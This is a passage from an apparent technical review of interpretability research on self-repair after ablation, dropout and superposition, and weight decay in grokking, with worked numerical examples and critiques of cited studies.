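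In Pythia models, the normalisation's response can be isolated because attention and MLP blocks in the same layer run in parallel, so only the normalisation can respond to a change in a last-layer head. Rushing and Nanda examined one such head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. When they replaced its output with a value from other text, $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens. It was above 1 on all of them when they used zeros instead.

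They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, and they rightly treat this as a rough indication. The raw values are too extreme to average, so they limit the share on each token to between 0 and 100%. An average of 30% could therefore mean that normalisation repairs 30% of the loss on every token, or all of it on three tokens in ten and none on the others.

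Normalisation can't account for the backup name movers. It multiplies the remaining logit difference, so a ratio of 1.02 would raise that difference by only 2%. But in GPT-2 small, the logit difference stayed at 95% of its original value after the main name-copying heads were removed.

Another mechanism is anti-erasure. Some neurons in late MLPs push down an answer that earlier components have pushed up, and if the earlier push disappears, they relax. Suppose again that head A adds 2.0 to the logit. Its removal has the same total effect whether a later component switches on or stops subtracting:

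| Later component | Its contribution with A | Its contribution without A | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | +1.5 | 0.5 |
| Eraser | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Self-repair is 1.5 in both cases, but ablation understates A's importance only in the first. In the second, A's net contribution to the intact model is only 0.5 because its output triggers the subtraction, so the direct effect overstates A's importance.

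Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often do much of the compensating when an attention head is ablated. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons compensated depended on the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so a list of the top neurons makes the process look simpler than it is.

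Erasure also played a part in GPT-2 small. After Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, the negative name movers suppressed the correct name less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to favour it. So some of the recovery that seemed to come from backup heads came from the negative heads.

### Spare parts or ordinary behaviour?

A backup head can be active in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined one of the known backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Before any ablation, the head gave 29% of its attention to the correct name and added 0.07 to the logit difference. Ablating the main name movers tripled its contribution to 0.21. The increase of 0.14 is still small next to the model's full logit difference of 3.56, so the recovery must come from many small changes or from a few larger ones elsewhere.

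Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that what looks like repair is a response the model makes all the time. Ordinary ablation can't test this, because it compares only two states, with the component and without it. They instead changed a signal by degrees, mainly in four models that had to judge statements true or false. They found one or two neurons per model that carried about half of the verdict, and set the signal in these neurons to a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is neutral between true and false, and −1 is its value for the opposite answer. They then measured the contribution $E_r$ of later neurons and other directions $r$ to the right verdict. If $r$ is a spare that switches on in an emergency, $E_r$ should stay flat and then jump. If it always responds in proportion, the result should be a straight line:

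$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A direction with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the signal more strongly as the signal grows. Of 81 directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between fairly well (an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

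Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, but their evidence is narrower than that. They picked the directions in the four larger models because those directions write words for truth and falsity, and three of the ten IOI heads did not fit the explanation. They also acknowledge that a line through a few doses can't rule out other smooth curves. They attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two figures come from different tasks and are shares of different things.

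*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information in Pythia-410M, one after another. Suppression by later heads fell almost to zero, as the counterweight account predicts, while backup heads contributed more. But when the experiment cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the later ones, the backup heads hardly responded and the suppressing heads contributed more than before. Backup heads must therefore react to something that reaches them indirectly. The two kinds of head respond differently to the same change, so a single explanation fits these results less well.

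The iterative inference hypothesis, which Rushing and Nanda discuss as a speculative possibility, would explain why a model has such heads even if training gave it no reason to prepare for damage. On this hypothesis, each layer refines the answer represented in the residual stream. Several heads can move names, but each does so only if no earlier head already has. If a researcher ablates the first head, the name is still missing when a later head reads the stream, so the later head moves it.

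There is some direct evidence for this. On more varied text, the backup name movers sometimes move names without any ablation, so they are useful to the intact model. They also start moving names when they receive the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. And when Rushing and Nanda added the output of a head in GPT-2 medium back into that head's own input, the head contributed less, as if its output were no longer needed. However, Rushing and Nanda also point out that heads for basic tasks, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups, and that the S-inhibition heads belong to a sequence of steps that depend on one another, rather than a series of steps that refine the same result.

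Later layers do revise the output of earlier ones in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, a layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (unrelated directions would have a similarity close to zero). Models learn this behaviour during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%.

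Patrawala and colleagues also scaled the earlier layer's contribution up and down. The larger it was, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. When they removed it completely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, which would count as repair in an ablation study. They caution that this last effect may have a separate cause, because removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

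This can't be how GPT-2 small compensates for its name movers, though, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in two of the seven model families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. They suggest that dropout may be the reason, since both designs apply it after the attention and MLP blocks. They did not test this, and the two families differ from the other five in many other ways. If their explanation is right, dropout discourages one kind of compensation, which is the opposite of what the original hypothesis would suggest.

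### What dropout might still do

The Chinchilla result shows that self-repair does not require dropout, but the mechanisms above don't establish whether dropout affects it. Normalisation would operate with or without dropout, but training with dropout could make counterweights stronger or leave more heads able to move names.

Controlled comparisons on other networks suggest that some forms of dropout do affect how much a network depends on individual components. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compares image classifiers trained with and without dropout of half the channels in the last convolutional layer. With dropout, removing any one unit from that layer did much less harm to the class that depended on it most, but the network was also 2% less accurate overall. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) dropped whole attention heads while training a translation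 model, and the trained model was more robust to missing heads.

Both methods remove entire units or heads during training, so they prepare the network for the same kind of removal that the researchers later test, which ordinary transformer dropout doesn't do. Both comparisons also measure only how well the network performs after the removal. A network that distributes its computation across many heads that are always active would do well on this test without any self-repair.

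To settle whether dropout causes backup behaviour in GPT-2 small, researchers would have to train the model repeatedly with dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, keeping the data, their order, the training length and the sets of initial weights the same. They would also need to train some networks with whole heads dropped, to check that the measurements can detect an effect when one is likely. In each network, they would identify the name movers by what they do, ablate them, and record what share of their direct effect the later heads restore, counting normalisation and released suppression separately. Dropout can also change how well a network learns the task, so the comparison should include networks with similar performance.

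Testing whether dropout contributes to backup behaviour takes more than a handful of networks. Suppose that the share of an ablated head's effect restored by later heads varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the higher of two dropout rates raises it by 10 points. Five networks at each rate would detect this difference only about 30% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 17 networks at each rate. If the restored share were the same at every rate, dropout would be irrelevant to the backup heads in GPT-2 small. If the share rose with the rate, Wang and colleagues would have been right that dropout is a contributing cause, even though other models develop self-repair without dropout.

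## Dropout, noise, sparsity penalties and polysemantic neurons

Researchers disagree about whether dropout, noise and sparsity penalties, which push most activations towards zero, make neurons more or less polysemantic. Most of the evidence comes from tiny networks in which the researchers chose the features themselves and can check which neurons represent each one.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, designed the network that most of these experiments build on. It receives $n$ numbers, each standing for one feature, squeezes them into a smaller number $m$ of neurons, and tries to restore the original list:

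$$h = Wx \qquad\qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of biases. Every feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance $I_i$, which sets how much an error in it adds to the loss:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

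The smallest version has two features and one neuron. The network can use the neuron for feature 1 and always output the average value of feature 2. Or it can store both features with $W = (1, -1)$, so that the neuron's value is $x_1 - x_2$. The ReLU then turns a positive value into an estimate of feature 1 and a negative value into an estimate of feature 2. These estimates are exact unless both features are active. If the features are 0.8 and 0.5, the neuron's value is 0.3, and the network outputs 0.3 and 0.

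Suppose the two features are equally important, each is active with probability $q = 1 - S$, and the shared neuron has no bias. The average loss is then $q^2/3$ if the features share the neuron and $q/3 - q^2/4$ if feature 1 has it alone.

| Each feature is active | Loss if they share | Loss if feature 1 has the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| Half the time | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 10% of the time | 0.003 | 0.031 |

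Superposition is better once the features are active less than 57% of the time. If feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, the threshold falls to 16%. Sparsity therefore favours superposition, and the model is more likely to represent important features.

Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks with five features and two neurons. When all features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks.

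Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, two features whose directions are at right angles do not interfere, but if those directions are at 45° to the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by whether feature directions overlap and a decoder can still recover each feature, not by what single neurons respond to.

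### Why dropout supports opposite predictions

At a dropout rate of 0.1, dropout removes a feature on a single neuron 10% of the time. If the network spreads the feature over four neurons, dropout removes all of it only 0.01% of the time, but leaves it untouched only 66% of the time. If the main harm comes from losing a feature completely, we would expect dropout to spread features out, which would make neurons polysemantic if features have to share them. We would expect dropout to concentrate each feature on few neurons if any disturbance to it is harmful.

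Squared error shows how the two effects trade off. Dropout usually scales up the surviving neurons to keep each neuron's average activation the same. At a dropout rate of 0.1, a feature of size 1 on one neuron then has a mean squared error of $0.1/0.9$, or 0.111. If the network spreads the feature evenly over four neurons and reads it back with the same weights, the error is only 0.028. The other 0.083 falls in the three directions orthogonal to the feature. If those neurons hold nothing else, this error is harmless, and spreading protects the feature well but uses three extra neurons. If they hold three other features, the error causes false readings of those features, and the total is 0.111 again.

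Packing in more features than neurons can increase the error that dropout causes. When five features form a pentagon in two neurons, the total error before the ReLU is 2.5 times as large, because a disturbance in the neurons affects all five overlapping directions. The ReLU removes some of this error. Opposite pairs avoid the extra error altogether, because dropout can change a positive value to zero but never to a negative one, so the partner feature stays inactive. This calculation suggests that dropout should favour extra copies of features where the network has spare neurons and discourage dense packing where it doesn't.

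### Dropout in the toy model

*Superposition and Dropout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this by adding dropout to the neurons of the network from Elhage and colleagues. With five features and two neurons, the networks formed at most opposite pairs of features, even at sparsities where the network without dropout arranges features in a pentagon. With 20 features and five neurons, dropout again reduced superposition when the features were very sparse.

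However, dropout slightly increased superposition when features differed in importance and were often active, because it led the network to represent less important features weakly instead of ignoring them. When all features were equally important, dropout only reduced superposition.

The networks with dropout also performed worse. A lower dropout rate of 0.15 gave intermediate results for both performance and superposition, and more training did not eliminate the difference. Poor performance alone doesn't explain the reduction in superposition, because an ordinary network trained only to the same level of performance still had much more of it. The author calls the proposed explanations "mostly speculative".

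### Redundancy is not polysemanticity

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that dropout favours polysemantic codes. They treat each layer as a noisy channel. If a layer has capacity $C$ and dropout erases a fraction $D$ of the neurons in each of $N$ layers, a code without redundancy retains about $C(1-D)^N$. A code that can correct errors retains about $C(1-D)$, however many layers there are. With a dropout rate of 0.1 and 12 layers, the code without redundancy retains about 28% of the capacity and the error-correcting code about 90%. Since error correction distributes information over several neurons, they expect noise to discourage codes in which each neuron has one meaning.

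They tested part of this argument by training a very deep network with dropout to preserve its input. The network learned to correct errors and did not lose a further share of the information in every layer. They also trained an image autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) at several dropout rates and measured how much of the variance in its activations lies along each of the main directions. With more dropout, a few directions generally accounted for more of the variance, which is a sign of redundancy.

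But redundant neurons need not be polysemantic. Six neurons that hold three features twice each are redundant, but each has a single meaning. Morcos and colleagues had this kind of copying in mind when they tested whether dropout protects image classifiers. The variance along the main directions also doesn't distinguish copies from mixtures, because rotating all the activations leaves it unchanged but can turn neurons with one meaning into neurons with many. Marshall and Kirchner therefore have evidence that dropout produces redundancy, but they did not measure how many features each neuron responds to. Others have nevertheless repeated the claim that dropout promotes polysemanticity, including *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), which uses it as background for a method of detecting unfamiliar inputs.

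Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured superposition in networks whose features they did not know in advance. They trained an SAE on a layer's activations, calculated the share $p_i$ of the total activation that belongs to each latent, and converted the entropy of these shares into a number of effective features:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}$$

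Four latents with equal shares of the activation give an $F$ of 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition, and a value above 1 means there are more effective features than neurons. In toy models where the true amount of superposition was known, its correlation with the measure was 0.94.

They then trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three parity tasks, in which the network must determine whether a group of four bits contains an odd number of ones. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%, with the largest drop in the narrowest networks.

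Dropout lowered this measure, although Bereska and colleagues note that the redundancy it encourages might be expected to raise it. They explain the decrease by separating polysemanticity from superposition. If dropout forces each feature to occupy several neurons, each neuron may respond to more features, while the layer as a whole has room for fewer. They connect this to earlier work on capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a network gives to each feature. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) uses capacity to explain which features share neurons. Each feature has a capacity of one half in an opposite pair and two fifths in the pentagon. A feature that needs several neurons to survive dropout uses capacity that others could have had, so the network drops the less essential features.

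The distinction is sound, because four neurons can combine the two properties in different ways:

| What the four neurons hold | Features per neuron | Neurons per feature | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 features, one on each neuron | 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 features, each copied to two neurons | 1 | 2 | No |
| 2 features, each spread over all four | 2 | 4 | No |
| 8 features in opposite pairs | 2 | 1 | Yes |

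Whether dropout has this double effect is less certain. Bereska and colleagues propose it as an interpretation and describe the experiment as preliminary. They measured effective features but not how many features each neuron responds to, and they rely on Marshall and Kirchner for that part of the explanation. A network that made plain copies, as in the second row, would also have room for fewer features, but its neurons would be easier to interpret. Accuracy also fell along with the number of features, so some networks may have had fewer features because they had learned less of the task. Comparing networks with equal accuracy, as the LessWrong post does, would help rule this out.

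The LessWrong post also contains some evidence against the double effect. In the networks with dropout, the features lined up with the neurons, so each opposite pair of features shared one neuron. In a pentagon, by contrast, one of the two neurons responds to all five features and the other to at least four. Dropout therefore reduced polysemanticity and superposition together. But those networks had fewer neurons than features, so they had no spare neurons for copies, and a wider network might respond differently.

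### How features collide

Lecomte and colleagues argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that a sparsity penalty, though meant to give neurons cleaner meanings, can also leave them polysemantic by accident, even if the network has more than enough neurons for every feature. An earlier write-up by the team, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how this happens in a network like the toy model, but without biases and with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the absolute size of the activations (an L1 penalty). Each training example has exactly one active feature.

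1. The initial weights are random, so each feature happens to start with a slightly larger weight on some neurons than on others.
2. Training pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, because the network benefits from representing the feature, and the penalty pushes every weight down by the same amount. Ignoring constants, a positive weight $w$ of feature $i$ changes at the rate
$$(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)\,w - \lambda$$
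3. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink. If $\lVert W_i \rVert^2$ is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.01, weights above 0.1 grow and weights below 0.1 shrink. The threshold rises as $\lVert W_i \rVert^2$ approaches 1, until a single neuron is left for the feature.
4. With $m$ neurons, two features have the same initial favourite with probability $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so about $n^2/2m$ pairs collide.
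5. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature causes a false reading of the other, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the false reading and both features can stay. This happens about half the time, which leaves roughly $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons.

For 100 features, the estimates are:

| Neurons | Colliding pairs | Polysemantic neurons |
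|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Collisions between features become rare only when the number of neurons reaches about the square of the number of features. The team trained networks of increasing width, and the number of polysemantic neurons followed the predicted trend. The network would have the same loss with one feature per neuron, but training doesn't separate two features that share a neuron without interfering. The team suggests splitting a polysemantic neuron into two copies, adding a little noise to each, and training further, in the hope that each copy keeps one feature.

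A commenter on the write-up objected that the result probably depends on features never being active together. If two features share a neuron and are both active, the network reconstructs both incorrectly, so separating them lowers the loss. By the earlier calculation, sharing adds $q^2/3$ to the loss for each pair, where $q$ is the fraction of the time each feature is active. This is about 0.003 when $q$ is 10% but only 0.00003 when $q$ is 1%. The team replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that somebody should test how much co-occurrence matters. Its effect probably depends on how long training lasts, since even a small difference in loss can eventually separate two features.

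The same commenter asked why the penalty was necessary, since without it every neuron would respond to every feature. The team agreed that every neuron would, but pointed out that without the penalty the network would work equally well if its activations were rotated, so the meaning of an individual neuron would be arbitrary. The penalty concentrates each feature on one neuron, and the random starting weights determine which features end up together, so a different seed should produce different pairs. It is therefore misleading to say that the penalty creates the polysemanticity.

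This also explains why other experiments found that L1 penalties make neurons less polysemantic. A penalty can remove most of the polysemanticity in a network and still leave some features sharing a neuron. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), too weak a penalty led to more polysemantic solutions, while too strong a penalty hurt task performance. Starting training with negative biases made neurons about as monosemantic as the best L1 penalty did, with a lower loss.

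### Sparse neurons from noisy training

Noise can produce sparse activations without an explicit sparsity penalty. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons to remove Gaussian noise from images or compressed versions of them. The more noise they added, the fewer neurons were active for any one image. Unlike dropout, Gaussian noise also disturbs neurons that should be off.

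The sparsity comes from the ReLU. Suppose a neuron's input has noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the input without noise is −0.1, just below the threshold, the neuron's average output is 0.35, all of it due to noise. If the input without noise is −2, the average is less than 0.01. Training therefore lowers the biases, which keeps neurons well below the threshold unless the image contains something they respond to strongly. Training also makes neurons' weights more distinct, because neurons with similar weights pick up the same noise and their errors add up when both are on.

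The effect also occurred in a small transformer. Bricken and colleagues added noise in front of every MLP in three-layer GPT-2 models and removed it later in training. At one of the higher noise levels, the share of neurons active fell as follows:

| MLP layer | Ordinary training | After training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 6% |
| 2 | 18% | 2% |
| 3 | 30% | 13% |

The noise did not significantly affect how well the models predicted text, except at the highest level. But the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier, fell from 82% to about 62% on new images, and its activations were sparser only because many neurons had stopped responding to anything.

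Bricken and colleagues suggest that noisy training might remove polysemanticity, but sparse activity doesn't show that it does. A neuron active on 2% of tokens could respond to one feature, or to two unrelated features that each occur on 1%. Their evidence that neurons specialise comes mainly from image networks, where many neurons learned to detect edges or spots.

Lecomte and colleagues, by contrast, list neural noise among the causes of incidental polysemanticity. Both results can be right. If noise concentrates each feature in a few neurons, it may create the same competition as an L1 penalty, and some features will then end up in the same neuron by chance. Noisy training would then make neurons fire less often but leave a minority of them representing two features. Testing this would require counting the features per neuron in a network trained with noise on inputs whose features are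 known.

### Penalising selectivity directly

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed the neurons of image classifiers more directly, by adding a term to the loss that rewards or penalises class selectivity. A neuron's selectivity compares its average activation on its favourite class with its average on all the others:

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

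A neuron that averages 3 on pictures of dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5 on the class selectivity index. Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity considerably with little or no loss of accuracy, and in some networks accuracy improved, while increasing selectivity lowered it. The classifiers therefore did not need neurons devoted to single classes, even though ordinary training produces some.

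However, class selectivity is only a rough guide to polysemanticity. A neuron that responds only to fur has one clear meaning but a low selectivity score, because many kinds of animal have fur. The result is a reason to doubt that forcing each neuron to respond to a single class can make neurons easier to interpret without harming the network, but it doesn't show that neurons with a single meaning are harmful.

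### Language models trained without dropout

Dropout has become less common in language models. BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and GPT-2 both used a rate of 0.1, while LLaMA's developers do not report using any. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether omitting dropout is a good idea by training BERT and two sizes of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) with and without it. Each model saw its training text only once, so it had little opportunity to overfit.

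The models trained without dropout predicted text better. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and BERT was better at answering questions. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it at all. Dropout reduced performance in the toy models too.

Liu and colleagues also tried to change facts stored in BERT. With MEND, which uses gradients to calculate weight changes, edits succeeded slightly more often in the model without dropout. With ReFT, which intervenes on the model's internal representations, they found no significant difference. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several copies of a fact, which makes it harder to change them all.

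This is only weak evidence for the redundancy that Marshall and Kirchner describe. The MEND success rates were all between about 99% and 100%, so the difference is tiny, though statistically significant. The model without dropout was also better overall, which might itself make it easier to edit. The editing experiments did not measure superposition or count the features that each neuron responds to.

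Dropout can't be the general cause of superposition, because sparse features were enough to produce it in the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained without dropout. The toy results suggest that a model like LLaMA may have more superposition than it would have had with dropout. The size of that effect is hard to guess, because wider networks were less sensitive to dropout in the parity experiments, and a language model has far wider layers but also far more features to store.

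The collision argument has a different limitation. *Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges that developers rarely train language models with an L1 penalty on activations. Something else, such as the nonlinear functions in MLP blocks, would have to make features compete for single neurons. The residual stream has no such function, so there is less reason to expect collisions there than among MLP neurons.

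The models that Liu and colleagues say they are releasing would be suitable for a direct test. A researcher could choose checkpoints that predict text equally well, train several SAEs from different seeds on each, and compare the number of effective features with and without dropout. The researcher could then count how many features each neuron responds to and see whether polysemanticity moves in the same direction as superposition or, as Bereska and colleagues propose, in the opposite direction.

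Ambiguous words can distort such counts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined SAE features that are active on words with two senses. Depending on the layer, 18% to 33% of these features responded to both senses without clearly distinguishing them, and a dictionary four times as large made little difference. A feature that is active on "bank" in texts about rivers and about money may seem to mix unrelated ideas when it only detects the word.

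## Weight decay and grokking

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, is central to a popular explanation of grokking. A network groks when it fits its training data but fails on new examples, then starts to get them right much later in training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported this in networks trained on small algorithmic datasets, and found that smaller datasets needed more training before the network generalised. Modular addition is a good test of the explanation because researchers know in detail which algorithm the network learns.

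### The network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100%.

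From the final weights they recovered the clock algorithm, which adds numbers as angles. The network does this at five frequencies at once and gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would not separate the answers well. At $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At $k = 35$ the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two leaves it with almost nothing.

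This formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed all frequencies except the five key ones from the logits, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the directions that carry those five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely. Networks trained from four other seeds used the same algorithm with different sets of three or four frequencies.

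Knowing the algorithm let them track its development during training with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits. It falls once the general algorithm starts to work, even if memorised answers still dominate the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when the key frequencies are removed from the logits. It rises as the network stops relying on memorisation.

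| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network has therefore mostly learned the general algorithm before test performance improves. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, so Nanda and colleagues concluded that weight decay drives both phases.

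### Why smaller weights might win

With weight decay, training in effect minimises

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{data}}$ is the loss on the training examples, $\theta$ is the list of all weights and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. Suppose that a network can fit the data either by memorising it or by applying a general rule, and that the rule reaches the same $L_{\text{data}}$ with smaller weights. Shifting from memorisation to the rule then lowers $L$ even after the network has fitted every training example. The hypothesis is that weight decay removes the memorising solution for this reason.

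Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Efficiency alone doesn't explain the delay before generalisation, so they add that the network learns the general circuit more slowly than the memorising one. In a simulation of the two circuits, the delay disappeared when both were equally quick to learn. When the general circuit was less efficient, the simulated network never generalised.

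Their theory also predicts an effect of dataset size. Suppose that memorising costs one unit of squared weight per example and that the general rule costs 2,000 units however many examples there are. Memorising is then cheaper for 1,000 examples and the rule is cheaper for 4,000, with a critical size of 2,000. Doubling $\lambda$ doubles both costs, so the critical size stays the same. Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on modular addition:

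- Memorising circuits should need larger weights as the dataset grows, and general circuits should not. Networks trained on random labels and networks that had fully generalised showed this difference, with a lot of variation between seeds.
- A network that has grokked should go back to memorising if training continues on a small enough subset. This "ungrokking" happened, with a sharp transition at a certain subset size.
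- The strength of weight decay should not affect the final accuracy after ungrokking. Curves for different strengths almost coincided.
- Near the critical size, some networks might generalise only partly. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, and one example ended at 83% test accuracy.

Ungrokking is the most convincing result because the general algorithm already answers every example in the subset correctly, so abandoning it cannot improve training accuracy. Partial generalisation is weaker evidence, because the theory allows it but doesn't require it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, since other researchers had seen grokking without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour the general circuit.

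### Grokking while the weights grow

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had also attributed grokking to the size of the weights, and used this explanation to induce it in networks trained on images, language and molecules. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found a counterexample. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons to add modulo 23, using plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew. They trained on 90% of the pairs, leaving only about 53 for testing, but they found the same pattern in a regression task they could analyse mathematically.

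Their explanation is that the network starts out "lazy", meaning that its weights move so little that it behaves like a linear model:

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x)\cdot(w - w_0)$$

A lazy network fits the data by recombining its initial features. It generalises later, when it enters the "rich" regime and its features change. In the regression task, the target is the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. With $D$ input dimensions, the network needs on the order of $D^2$ examples to generalise with its initial features, and on the order of $D$ with learned features. For $D = 100$, that is roughly 10,000 examples compared with roughly 100, and grokking is possible with training sets between those sizes.

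Kumar and colleagues controlled the laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is large, small weight changes can fit the data, so the features hardly change. Raising $\alpha$ lengthened the delay and lowering $\alpha$ removed it, including in the transformer from Nanda and colleagues. In that transformer, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 also removed the delay, and raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. Kumar and colleagues therefore see weight decay as one way to push a network out of the lazy regime.

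Kumar and colleagues also argue that their results contradict circuit efficiency, because the general solution had larger weights than the solution before it. This doesn't quite follow. Circuit efficiency is about how large the weights must be for each solution to reach the same training loss, but they compared weights at two moments in one training run. Memorising might have needed even larger weights to reach the same loss. Their results do show that grokking can occur without the weights shrinking.

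### When the arithmetic runs out

The lazy-to-rich account doesn't explain why most networks fail to grok without regularisation. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that no value of $\alpha$ made an unregularised network grok when the network was deeper or was trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. They attribute this to rounding errors.

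Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its cross-entropy loss further by scaling up all its logits, which changes none of its answers. Suppose the right answer's logit is 25 above each of the other 112. In the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, the others then add a total of about $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$ to the right answer's 1. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this sum to 1, so the computed loss is exactly zero and the gradient for the right answer vanishes. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. It can stop learning before the network has made any progress on new examples. Weight decay prevents it by limiting the size of the weights and therefore of the logits.

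They tested this by changing the arithmetic, the loss and the optimiser, all without weight decay. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic postponed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further. Next, they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & x \ge 0 \\ 1/(1-x) & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

With this version, StableMax, a network with two hidden layers grokked addition modulo 113 after training on 40% of the pairs. With the ordinary loss it had stayed at chance. Its weights grew substantially as it generalised. The altered optimiser, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient $g$ that points along the current weights:

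$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\theta^\top g}{\theta^\top \theta}\,\theta$$

This leaves almost no delay, and one transformer reached 100% test accuracy on modular subtraction within 400 steps.

StableMax is a better counterexample to the original hypothesis than ⊥Grad. ⊥Grad blocks weight growth along the same direction in which weight decay shrinks the weights, so someone defending the hypothesis could call it a substitute for weight decay. StableMax doesn't restrict weight growth, although it does change the loss.

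### Necessary, sufficient, faster or selective?

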